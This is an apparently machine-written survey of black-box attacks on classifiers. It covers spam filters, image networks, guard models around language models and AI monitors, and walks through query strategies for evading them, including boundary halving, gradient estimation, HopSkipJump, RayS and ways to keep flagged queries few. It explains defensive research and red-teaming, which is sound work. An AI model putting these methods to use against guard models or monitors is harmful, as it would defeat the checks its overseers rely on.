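# Automated black-box probing of classifiers, content filters and AI monitors

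## What repeated queries reveal about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, banks use them to pick out fraudulent payments, and companies that run large language models use them to block requests for help with weapons. Anyone who can send a classifier an input and observe the result learns something about how it sorts. Automated black-box probing means using a program to do this many times, without seeing the classifier's weights or code. Attackers may do this to find a harmful input that passes, and testers may do it with the owner's consent to find the same weakness first, which is called red-teaming.

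The problem is older than language models. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who opens a dummy account on a public email service, sends drafts to it and checks which ones land in the spam folder. The spammer learns how the filter classifies each draft even though the provider has published nothing about the filter.

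### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a number before they return a label. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial for developers, uses the example of a spam filter that outputs a score between 0 and 1, representing the probability that an email is spam. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags every email that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 both go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the first does.

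Such a filter can put a legitimate email in the spam folder, which is a false positive or false alarm, or let a spam email into the inbox, which is a false negative or miss. Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold can eliminate both kinds of error only if every spam email scores higher than every legitimate one.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures a moderator's false-alarm rate, the share of benign items it flags, and its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Among the general-purpose language models tested as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their overall accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that Llama's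 errors were mostly false alarms and OLMo's were mostly misses.

An attacker's chances of getting past the classifier depend directly on its miss rate. The false-alarm rate matters too, because it limits how low the operator can set the threshold and how harshly they can punish a single flag without harming ordinary users.

### What comes back from a query

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines query access as the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions. A black-box attacker has little beyond this access, whereas a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Black-box attackers can rarely send unlimited queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, lists the usual constraints as rate limits, the price of each query, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. Together these set the query budget,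 the number of inputs an attacker can send before money, time or access runs out.

The content of each answer matters as much as the number of answers. With label feedback, the attacker gets only the verdict. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a similar case, in which a classifier cuts off a Claude model's response and the interface returns a refusal with a category and an explanation. With score feedback, the answer also includes a number. OpenAI offers developers a free, rate-limited moderation model that returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Developers who build applications on the model see those scores, but their users see only what the developers pass on. Many commercial services fall between label and score feedback, returning scores for only the few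 most likely classes.

A classifier that returns scores can reveal more to an attacker than one that returns only labels. Suppose a spam message scores 0.92 against a threshold of 0.5, and the spammer has twenty possible wording changes, five of which lower the score by 0.10 each while the rest do nothing. If the spammer tests the changes one at a time and sees only labels, every query returns "spam" because no single change lowers the score enough. With scores, the same twenty queries show which five changes help. If their effects add up, the message with all five scores 0.42 and passes.

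Attack algorithms do this on inputs with thousands of dimensions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write the quantity that the attacker wants to push down as

f(x) = p₁(x) − p₂(x),

where x is the input and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to its leading class and to the runner-up. In the simplest method, random search, the attacker draws a random direction u, takes a small step of size μ along it, and computes

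h = f(x + μu) − f(x).

If h is negative, the step has weakened the current verdict and the attacker keeps it; otherwise the attacker discards it and draws again. In a second method, the attacker uses m queries to test m random directions and averages the directions, weighting each by its own h/μ. The average estimates the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest, and the attacker steps the opposite way. Either search succeeds when the verdict flips and, in the formal statement in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), fails if the query budget runs out first.

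If the classifier returns only a label instead of a score, h in these formulas is zero for almost every small step, because the verdict doesn't change. A small step can produce a different verdict only when x is already next to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. Even there, a two-way verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a score with three decimal places has about a thousand possible values and can carry close to ten bits.

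Javeri and colleagues describe score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often than label-only ones. But an attack benefits only if it can use the scores effectively. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top class's score visible. Their own score-based attack clearly beat the previous best for that setting, but an existing label-only attack, which ignored the score, mostly beat both.

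Operators can also alter the probabilities a classifier returns, and Javeri and colleagues propose a wrapper that does this to steer the attacker's search in the wrong direction. The wrapper limits the total distortion and keeps the top class unchanged, so an attacker can still ignore the probabilities and use only the labels.

### Evading, locating and copying

Probing can serve three aims, which differ considerably in the number of queries they need. Evasion means finding a bad input that the classifier accepts as good, and one such input is enough. Locating the decision boundary means finding where the classifier's output changes, either at a few points or, at the extreme, everywhere. Model extraction means building a copy of the model from its outputs.

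An attacker can evade some classifiers without learning most of their behaviour. Nelson and colleagues proved this for a broad family of classifiers, in which either the flagged inputs or the passed inputs form a convex set (a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its members). For this family, an attacker can find an evading input that changes their preferred input by close to the minimum possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Reconstructing the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries.

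Extraction takes more work but can also be more useful to an attacker. NIST notes that an exact copy is out of reach, so the realistic goal is a model that performs about as well on the same task. It also says that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. Someone with a good copy can study it with white-box methods and test candidate inputs on it privately, where the owner's rate limits and account bans don't apply.

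### Halving the interval

Labels become far more useful once the attacker has one input that the classifier passes and one that it flags. The verdict changes somewhere on the line between them, and the attacker can narrow down where by querying the midpoint. The midpoint then replaces the endpoint that has the same label, and the attacker repeats the process. Each query halves the interval that contains the change, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold and twenty shrink it about a millionfold.

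Binary search narrows a starting gap G to a tolerance η in log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up. Nelson and colleagues note that no other procedure has a better worst case. For images, the midpoint is a blend of the two pictures. For text, the attacker can list the edits that turn one version of a message into the other and apply half of them, since there is no halfway point between two words.

If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, about half of the midpoints the search tests will be flagged, so a ten-query search produces about five flagged queries. An operator who counts flags will notice the search sooner than one who counts queries.

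Finding one boundary point is usually a step in a larger attack. The image attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses binary search to reach the boundary, probes around that point to estimate which way to move, takes a step, and then uses binary search to return to the boundary. The direction estimate is valid only at the boundary, because small changes affect the label only there. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) applies the same search to tabular data. The attack starts with an ordinary record and tries larger and larger changes until the verdict flips, which gives the search its second endpoint.

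*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) puts the usual number of queries per direction at about 20, rather than the ideal ten, for a precision of one in a thousand. The formula gives ten only when the starting gap is one unit long, and finding a second endpoint also takes queries. At 20 queries each, comparing a hundred directions takes 2,000, so newer methods reduce the number of queries. The one in that paper tests two directions at the same distance and drops a direction as soon as it fails there. NIST reports that recent label-only and score-based techniques can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

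### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who learns nothing from the classifier's answers can still get through by trying repeatedly. If the classifier misses each attempt independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. When m is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

| Attempts | Chance of a success, miss rate 1% | Chance of a success, miss rate 0.1% |
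| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Cutting the number of attempts tenfold therefore helps the defender about as much as cutting the miss rate tenfold, and it may be much easier. If the operator closes an account at its first flag, every attempt either succeeds or ends the account. Ten accounts then allow the attacker only ten failures, which gives about a 10% chance of success. Getting back to 63% takes a hundred accounts, so the attacker's budget depends on what an account costs.

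Banning an account at its first flag is hard in practice because bad inputs are usually rare. Google's tutorial gives the example of a mail stream in which 0.01% of emails are spam. A million such emails include 100 spam messages, and a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 legitimate ones. If each email came from a different sender, this rule would shut out about a hundred innocent people for every spammer. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, lists acting against accounts that submit flagged content as one use of its model, but an operator will probably want to see several flags first. If the operator bans each account at its third flag, ten accounts allow thirty failed attempts, and the chance that at least one attempt gets past a filter with a 1% miss rate rises to 26%.

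The weak point in all these figures is the assumption that attempts are independent. Many classifiers return the same verdict every time for the same input, so sending one message a hundred times counts as one attempt. Rewordings of one request also resemble each other, so their results may be correlated. In the extreme case, a 1% miss rate could mean that the filter always passes 1% of topics and always catches the rest. A hundred rewordings of a request on a randomly chosen topic would then have a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% expected from independent attempts.

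Adaptive attackers, who choose each query based on earlier answers, succeed more often than blind guessers because they move toward regions where misses are more common. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each answer. The chance of at least one success in thirty attempts is then just over half, compared with 26% for blind guessing. When they work, the halving search and the score-guided search improve much faster than that. A miss rate from a fixed test set can badly understate what a persistent attacker will achieve, because nobody adjusted the test inputs in response to the classifier. NIST similarly criticises the research literature, where defences have repeatedly looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it calls for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks.

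### Guard models and monitors

The same quantities apply to the filters around language models. A guard model is a separate model that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and can block them. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard, which Meta built by further training its Llama 2 language model, and WildGuard, which detects malicious intent in user queries, safety risks in responses, and refusals.

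When a guard is a language model, its score is the probability of a word. The guard in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and the operator sets a threshold between 0 and 1 to make this first judgment stricter or more lenient. The operator can't make this adjustment if a guard exposes only its written verdict.

Hu ran four dedicated guards on the same items as the general-purpose models. The guards raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the kinds of content that their documentation does not cover. Such a miss does not necessarily mean that a guard fails at the job its developers built it for. Developers also deliberately limit what a classifier looks for. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acknowledges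 that they occasionally block legitimate requests.

A monitor has a wider role than a guard model. It reviews the activity of users or AI agents and reports what looks harmful, whether or not it can block anything. It may be part of a control protocol, a set of rules for using an AI system safely even if that system may be trying to cause harm. Some monitors are asynchronous, meaning they review activity afterwards and return no verdict to the users or agents being monitored. A search by halving doesn't work against these monitors because it needs a verdict on each query.

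## Linear spam filters and the number of queries needed to evade them

A spammer can always get some message past a filter, because ordinary mail goes through. It is harder to get through a message that still sells the product. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, first asked how many queries this takes. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly, which is rarely true.

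In their version of the problem, the attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and can query the filter with any others. The attacker also has an ideal message, xᵃ, the spam they would most like to send. Any other message x has a cost

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ is the value of the message's i-th feature, such as how often it contains a link, and aᵢ is what the attacker loses by changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost a spammer more than removing most other words.

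The attacker wants to find the lowest-cost message that the filter passes, or one whose cost is at most k times the minimum. Lowd and Meek treat a family of filters as easy to evade if an attacker can always find such a message using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two starting messages.

### Measuring the weights

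A linear filter multiplies each of its n features by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T.

Naive Bayes filters, a popular kind that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, have this form. When the features can take any real value, Lowd and Meek's algorithm works as follows:

1. The attacker takes the flagged message and changes its features one at a time to match the passed message. At some point the verdict flips. The feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives the sign. This takes at most n queries.
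2. A halving search on that feature finds a message that only just passes. The attacker then moves the feature one more unit away from the boundary, so the message falls short of the threshold by that feature's weight, which becomes the unit of measurement.
3. For every other feature, the attacker searches for the change that brings the flag back. If half a unit is enough, the feature weighs twice as much as the first one. If even a very large change in either direction does nothing, the attacker treats the weight as zero.
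4. The attacker returns to the ideal message, picks the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, and searches for the smallest change to it that gets the message through.

Changing a single feature is enough because the score and the attacker's cost are both sums over features. For the same total cost, changing only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost lowers the score at least as much as changing several.

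The result has a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε > 0 the attacker chooses. Nelson and colleagues put the number of queries at O(nL), where n is the number of features and L is the number of halvings in one search, so doubling the number of features about doubles the number of queries.

### A filter with three features

Suppose a filter counts sales phrases (x₁), links (x₂) and words typical of office mail (x₃) per hundred words of a message. It computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ and flags any message that scores above 10. The attacker can see only whether a message is flagged. The spam the attacker most wants to send is at (4, 6, 4), which scores 20 and is flagged. An ordinary message at (1, 1, 10) scores −5 and passes.

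Cutting the spam's sales phrases from 4 to 1 lowers its score to 11, which is still too high to pass. Cutting its links from 6 to 1 as well lowers the score to 1, and the message passes, so links have a positive weight. A binary search between 1 and 6 links finds the boundary at 5.5. The attacker then removes one link, leaving 1 sales phrase, 4.5 links and 4 office words. Adding two-thirds of a sales phrase to this message brings it back to the boundary, so a sales phrase has 1.5 times the weight of a link. Removing two office words instead also brings it back to the boundary, so an office word has −0.5 times the weight of a link. With the link weight set to 1, these are the filter's true weights divided by two.

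Now suppose that each unit of change costs the attacker 4 for sales phrases, 3 for links and 1 for office words.

| Change to the ideal spam | Weight per unit of cost | Change needed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer sales phrases | 0.375 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Fewer links | 0.333 | 5 | 15 |
| More office words | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

Padding the message with office words is the easiest way to evade the filter, even though they have the smallest weight of the three. The last search ends at (4, 6, 14), which scores exactly 10 and passes. The whole attack takes roughly fifty queries at a precision of about a hundredth of a unit.

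An attacker who sees the classifier's scores would need far fewer queries. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, notes that such an attacker can copy a linear classifier with n + 1 queries, which is four here, by solving a system of linear equations.

### Yes-or-no features

Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so an attacker can't run a binary search over a feature's value. Lowd and Meek prove that for such filters it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given word can ever change the verdict, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A word with a tiny weight may matter only if some combination of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is a well-known hard problem.

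The attacker can do without this knowledge. If every change counts equally, they can start from the message that passes and list all its changes from the ideal spam. They then undo single changes, or replace two changes with one new one, whenever the result still passes. Each successful step leaves one fewer change. When no step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would lower the spam score by more than the two least effective changes in the current message combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with it.

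The algorithm can still stop before it reaches the optimum. Suppose a spam message scores 10 points too high, and two available words would each lower its score by 5. The attacker's current version instead uses three other words that each lower it by 3.4. Dropping one of them lowers the score by only 6.8 in total, and replacing two of them with one of the better words lowers it by 8.4. Neither version passes, so the algorithm stops at three changes, even though the two 5-point words alone would be enough.

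### Tests on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this algorithm on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the recipients. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to telling spam from other mail. Each had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The researchers set each filter's threshold to flag 10% of the legitimate test mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to inconsistent labelling.

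The simulated attacker didn't know the list of features and had to guess words from a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 random words. Adding or disguising a word counted as one change. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and word list.

| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
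| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every row, the median attack came within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst exceeded it by 50%, within the guaranteed factor of two. These figures exclude the 16% of trials against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

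Most of the queries in the dictionary trials did little to reduce the number of changes needed. Against naive Bayes, the attacker who tried only common words used about a tenth as many queries and needed 11 more changes. But even 9,000 queries is a lot for one email account.

Spammers can use the results of their queries for many messages. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that would get half of the currently blocked spam past the same two filters. An attacker who made no queries, and picked words that were common in public English texts but rare in spam, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. With about 3,000 queries, the attacker needed 59 words against naive Bayes, and with about 4,000, 20 against maximum entropy. More than 60,000 queries reduced these numbers to 29 and 9. Lowd and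 Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam at the same false-alarm rate, but it was easier to evade with queries. This was because it gave some words very large weights, so a few of those words, chosen well, could outweigh everything else in a message.

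The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Before retraining, their attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters caught by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on data that included examples of the attacks, both filters caught about as much of the disguised spam as they had originally caught of the undisguised spam. Retraining helps only if the operator can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

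### Filters with one convex class

In 2012, Nelson and colleagues published the final version of their work extending the theory to classifiers with at least one convex class. With a linear filter, the flagged and passed messages both form convex sets. With an anomaly detector that passes everything inside a sphere around normal network traffic and flags the rest, only the passed class is convex.

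When the flagged class is convex, the attacker doesn't need to measure the weights. They choose a budget and change one feature at a time by as much as it allows, in both directions, which gives 2n messages to query. In the three-feature example, a budget of 8 gives six messages. Three of them look more like spam than the original and stay flagged. The other three, (2, 6, 4), (4, 3.3, 4) and (4, 6, 12), score about 14, 14.7 and 12, so they are flagged too. Every message that costs 8 or less is a weighted average of these six, and a convex set that contains all six also contains their weighted averages, so no message within the budget will pass.

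With a budget of 12, the version with extra office words scores 8 and passes, while the others are still flagged. The attacker drops the other directions and narrows the budget between 8 and 12 using only office words, without learning how much weight the filter gives to a link or a sales phrase.

This search also takes O(nL) queries, and a refined version takes O(L + √L·n). Nelson and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of n and L. If a filter has 1,000 features, the initial upper bound on the cost is 1,000 times the lower bound, and the tolerance is 1%, then L is 10. The simple search needs at most 20,000 queries in this case, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000. Many of these queries get flagged, because the search can rule out a budget only after the filter flags a query in every remaining direction.

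If only the passed class is convex, the best method Nelson and colleagues give is a random walk through the passed region, which takes on the order of n⁵ queries for n features, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it is about 10¹⁵ queries, far beyond any real query budget.

The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures changes to a message. Suppose the flagged class is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance instead of adding up the changes to each feature. The messages within a given distance of the original then form a ball, and the number of flagged points needed to enclose a slightly smaller ball can grow exponentially with the number of features. By Nelson and colleagues' formula for 100 features, guaranteeing an evading message with at most twice the minimum change takes more than a million queries in the worst case,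 and getting within 10% of the minimum takes about 10³⁷. An attacker who will accept a more heavily altered message doesn't need such a guarantee.

### Evading without copying

For linear classifiers, copying the boundary takes about as many queries as evading it. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, showed why the two query counts can differ for convex classes in general. Their proof uses the n-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has 2ⁿ faces. Each face can have a low peak or not, and the shape stays convex either way. A query at one face gives no information about the peaks on the others.

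In 20 dimensions, copying the filter exactly would require checking about a million faces of the shape. Suppose the filter flags everything inside the shape and the attacker's ideal message is at its centre. If the size of a change to the message is the sum of the changes to each feature, the smallest change that evades the filter is through one of the shape's 40 corners, and the peaks on the faces don't affect it, so the attacker has to search only 40 directions.

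Goyal and Rademacher also show that the number of queries needed to make an approximate copy of the shape must grow exponentially with the square root of d/ε, where d is the number of dimensions and ε the error allowed. This holds even if the attacker may query any point and also receives random points from inside the shape. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) gives a similar result for convex sets that are symmetric about their centre. It shows that a learner making polynomially many queries can beat random guessing only by a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

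Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently copy the result by collecting the classifier's verdicts on similar data and running the same kind of learning algorithm on them. This appears to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because the defender cannot efficiently learn the hard convex shapes either. They also measure a copy's accuracy on the kind of data that the defender trained on. A copy that agrees with a filter on nearly all ordinary mail could still be wrong about the odd messages that a spammer constructs, so it may be less useful for evasion than its accuracy suggests.

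### Neural networks and text that must keep its meaning

Neural networks generally have no convex class. If a network flags all six messages in the budget search, a blend of them might still pass, so the attacker can't rule out a passing message closer to the ideal one. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues point out that a separate region of passed inputs could lie arbitrarily close to the attacker's ideal message, where a search along a few lines would miss it. Attacks on image networks therefore search locally along the boundary and accept the result, even though a closer input may exist.

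The loss of these guarantees doesn't make neural networks safe. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) studied an attacker who knows everything about a classifier except its training examples and any randomness in training. They counted the queries this attacker needs to cause half as many errors as someone with full knowledge could. On a simple two-dimensional task, attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, takes a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the classifier's boundary depends only on nearby examples, so an attacker who learns one stretch learns little about the rest. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks might be far less secure, though their proofs cover only artificial tasks.

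Text poses a further problem for the attacker. The theory assumes that the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a real query has to be a message, and some combinations match no message. Nelson and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their algorithms in practice, along with noisy answers and features that the attacker knows only in part.

The cost formula also assumes that each change damages the message independently of the others. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, but a sentence can be completely reworded and still mean the same thing. Padding worked on the Hotmail filters because they added up word weights without regard to order, and the sales pitch remained intact among the extra words. A neural classifier that processes words in context doesn't give each word a fixed weight that an attacker could measure. The attacker has to search among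 rewordings that keep the meaning, and the theory provides no list of directions to try and no bound on the number of queries for that search.

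## Image filters and the cost of flagged queries

Attackers can find an image that evades a filter more easily than text that does, because they can change an image slightly without changing what it shows. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 numbers, and people may not notice small changes to all of them.

Most experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a widely used network that classifies them. An attack usually counts as successful if changing a photograph within a set limit makes the network give it any wrong label. Researchers measure the change either as straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the pixel values, or as the largest change to any single value. Query counts for one measure don't apply to the other.

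### Label-only attacks since 2017

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on networks of this size. The attacker starts from an image with a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. In each round, the attacker takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and queries the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again. The attacker undoes any step that brings back the correct label. Along a flat stretch of boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so the attacker shortens the steps if far fewer do.

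The walk ended about as close to the original photographs as white-box attacks did, but it took about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. Getting to changes that people could hardly see took far fewer queries. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. They show five successful images per model, most of which needed larger changes than the ImageNet photographs did. These examples show that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it does.

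Boundary Attack makes poor use of its queries, because a failed step tells the attacker only to go back. HopSkipJump, the method in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that alternates between halving searches and direction estimates, uses both kinds of answer. Once a halving search has reached a point x just on the wrong-label side of the boundary, the attacker adds B small random changes to x, queries each result, and estimates the direction that leads away from the correct label as

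g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length one, δ is the size of the change, and φ is +1 if the network returns a wrong label and −1 if it returns the correct one. The attacker then moves x in that direction, starting with a long step and halving it until the network returns a wrong label, and begins the next round.

Suppose an image has only two values and the boundary is a vertical line with the wrong labels on its right. The attacker tests the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The attacker keeps the two that point right, reverses the two that point left, and averages all four to get (0.7, 0), which points directly away from the correct label. For an image with 150,528 values, the estimate is much rougher. HopSkipJump uses 100 samples in the first round and more in later ones.

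If x is slightly too far from the boundary, most samples return a wrong label, and their random directions add noise to the estimate. HopSkipJump reduces this noise by subtracting the average answer, φ̄, from each answer:

g = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b.

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median straight-line distance from the original image of 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000, compared with 36.86 and 2.71 for Boundary Attack. Forcing one particular wrong label was much harder, and HopSkipJump still had a distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. An attacker who wants to get past a filter has the easier task, since any verdict other than "flagged" will do.

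In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) dropped the direction estimate and designed an attack for the other measure, the largest change to any single value. Their attacker changes every value by the same amount and searches only over whether each goes up or down. The attacker starts with all values going up, then reverses the direction of change for one block of values at a time and uses a single query to check whether the image still gets a wrong label at the current size of change. If it does, a binary search finds how much smaller the change can be; otherwise, the attacker discards the reversal. The blocks get smaller as the search goes on.

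RayS succeeded on 99.8% of the ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, using a median of 296 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9%. Its median was lower, at 183 queries, but both medians count only successful attacks. RayS also exposed weak defences. One specially trained network kept an accuracy of 73% against a standard white-box attack but only 45% against RayS, which used only the labels the network returned.

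Later attacks need far fewer queries than these three. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that earlier work typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image, and designed an attack for limits below 1,000. It saves queries by searching over far fewer numbers, 972 in one example, and expanding the result to a full-sized change to the image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports a median of 39 queries on ImageNet, against 263 for RayS on the same test. With a cap of 100 queries, its attack succeeded on 66% of photographs and RayS on 25%. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it typically needed 10 to 20 queries.

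### Pricing a flag

All these counts treat a harmless holiday photograph and a blocked pornographic one as equally expensive queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for security filters, because a platform may suspend an account that keeps uploading flagged material but has little reason to act against ordinary uploads. They give the cost of an attack as

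cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the base cost of each, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, and c_flagged the penalty for each flag. Only the filter's verdict counts. A puppy picture that the filter mistakes for pornography incurs the penalty, and a pornographic picture that passes doesn't.

Few ImageNet photographs would break a platform's rules, so Debenedetti and colleagues treated each photograph's original class as the flagged one. They counted the queries that tuned versions of several attacks needed to reduce the median straight-line distance from the original photograph to 10, or the median largest change to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. OPT, an attack from 2018, measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundary along many random lines.

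| Attack | Measure of change | Queries | Flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | Straight-line distance | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. RayS made about one-eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump on the same measure, but about one-seventh as many flagged queries.

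Suppose each query costs one cent and each flag adds ten cents. On the "largest change" measure, HopSkipJump then costs $215 per image and RayS costs $28. If each flag instead adds $10, the costs rise to about $17,900 and $2,400, and the one-cent charges make up well under 1% of either bill. At that price, an attacker would make many more ordinary queries to avoid a few flags.

Attacks that use scores can also produce many flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that these attacks typically start from the flagged image and improve it step by step, so nearly every query before the final success is flagged.

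### Dropping eggs

Debenedetti and colleagues used a well-known puzzle to find a way to trade flagged queries for unflagged ones. The puzzle is to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, the solver has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because they can't continue once it breaks. With two eggs, they can drop the first from every tenth floor, for example, and once it breaks, use the second to check the floors in between.

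An attacker can search for a filter's decision boundary by querying points on the line between an image that passes and the flagged original. A binary search starts at the midpoint, where the query is as likely to be flagged as not. An attacker who instead starts at the passing image and moves towards the original in small steps gets only one flag, when a step crosses the boundary.

The table compares three searches over 1,000 positions, assuming the boundary is equally likely to be at any of them and each query has a base cost of 1. The two-stage search first moves about 32 positions at a time, then checks the last stretch one by one.

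| Search | Average queries | Average flags | Cost if a flag adds 1 | Cost if a flag adds 100 | Cost if a flag adds 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | 10 | 5 | 15 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two stages | about 32 | 2 | 34 | 232 | 2,032 |
| One position at a time | about 500 | 1 | 501 | 600 | 1,500 |

Each search does best at one of the three penalties. They all locate the boundary with the same precision, gaining about ten bits of information, but the halving search gains about two bits per flag, while the one-by-one search gains all ten from a single flag.

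An attacker can sometimes avoid even that flag. In RayS, the attacker often only needs to know that a reversal has made the change smaller, not exactly where the boundary is, so they can stop once the improvement is large enough, before reaching the boundary.

The trick doesn't help with queries that test a single direction near the boundary. If the boundary is flat, about half of these queries are flagged. Boundary Attack uses only such queries, and they make up 93% of HopSkipJump's queries on the straight-line measure. In OPT, by contrast, 98% of the queries belong to searches along a line. An attacker can rearrange these searches, although they had long made OPT look inefficient.

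### What the trade saves

Debenedetti and colleagues' versions of the attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals, depending on the attack and task. The largest reduction was for OPT on ImageNet, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686. This is fewer than the original HopSkipJump's 953, although OPT is older and makes far more queries in total.

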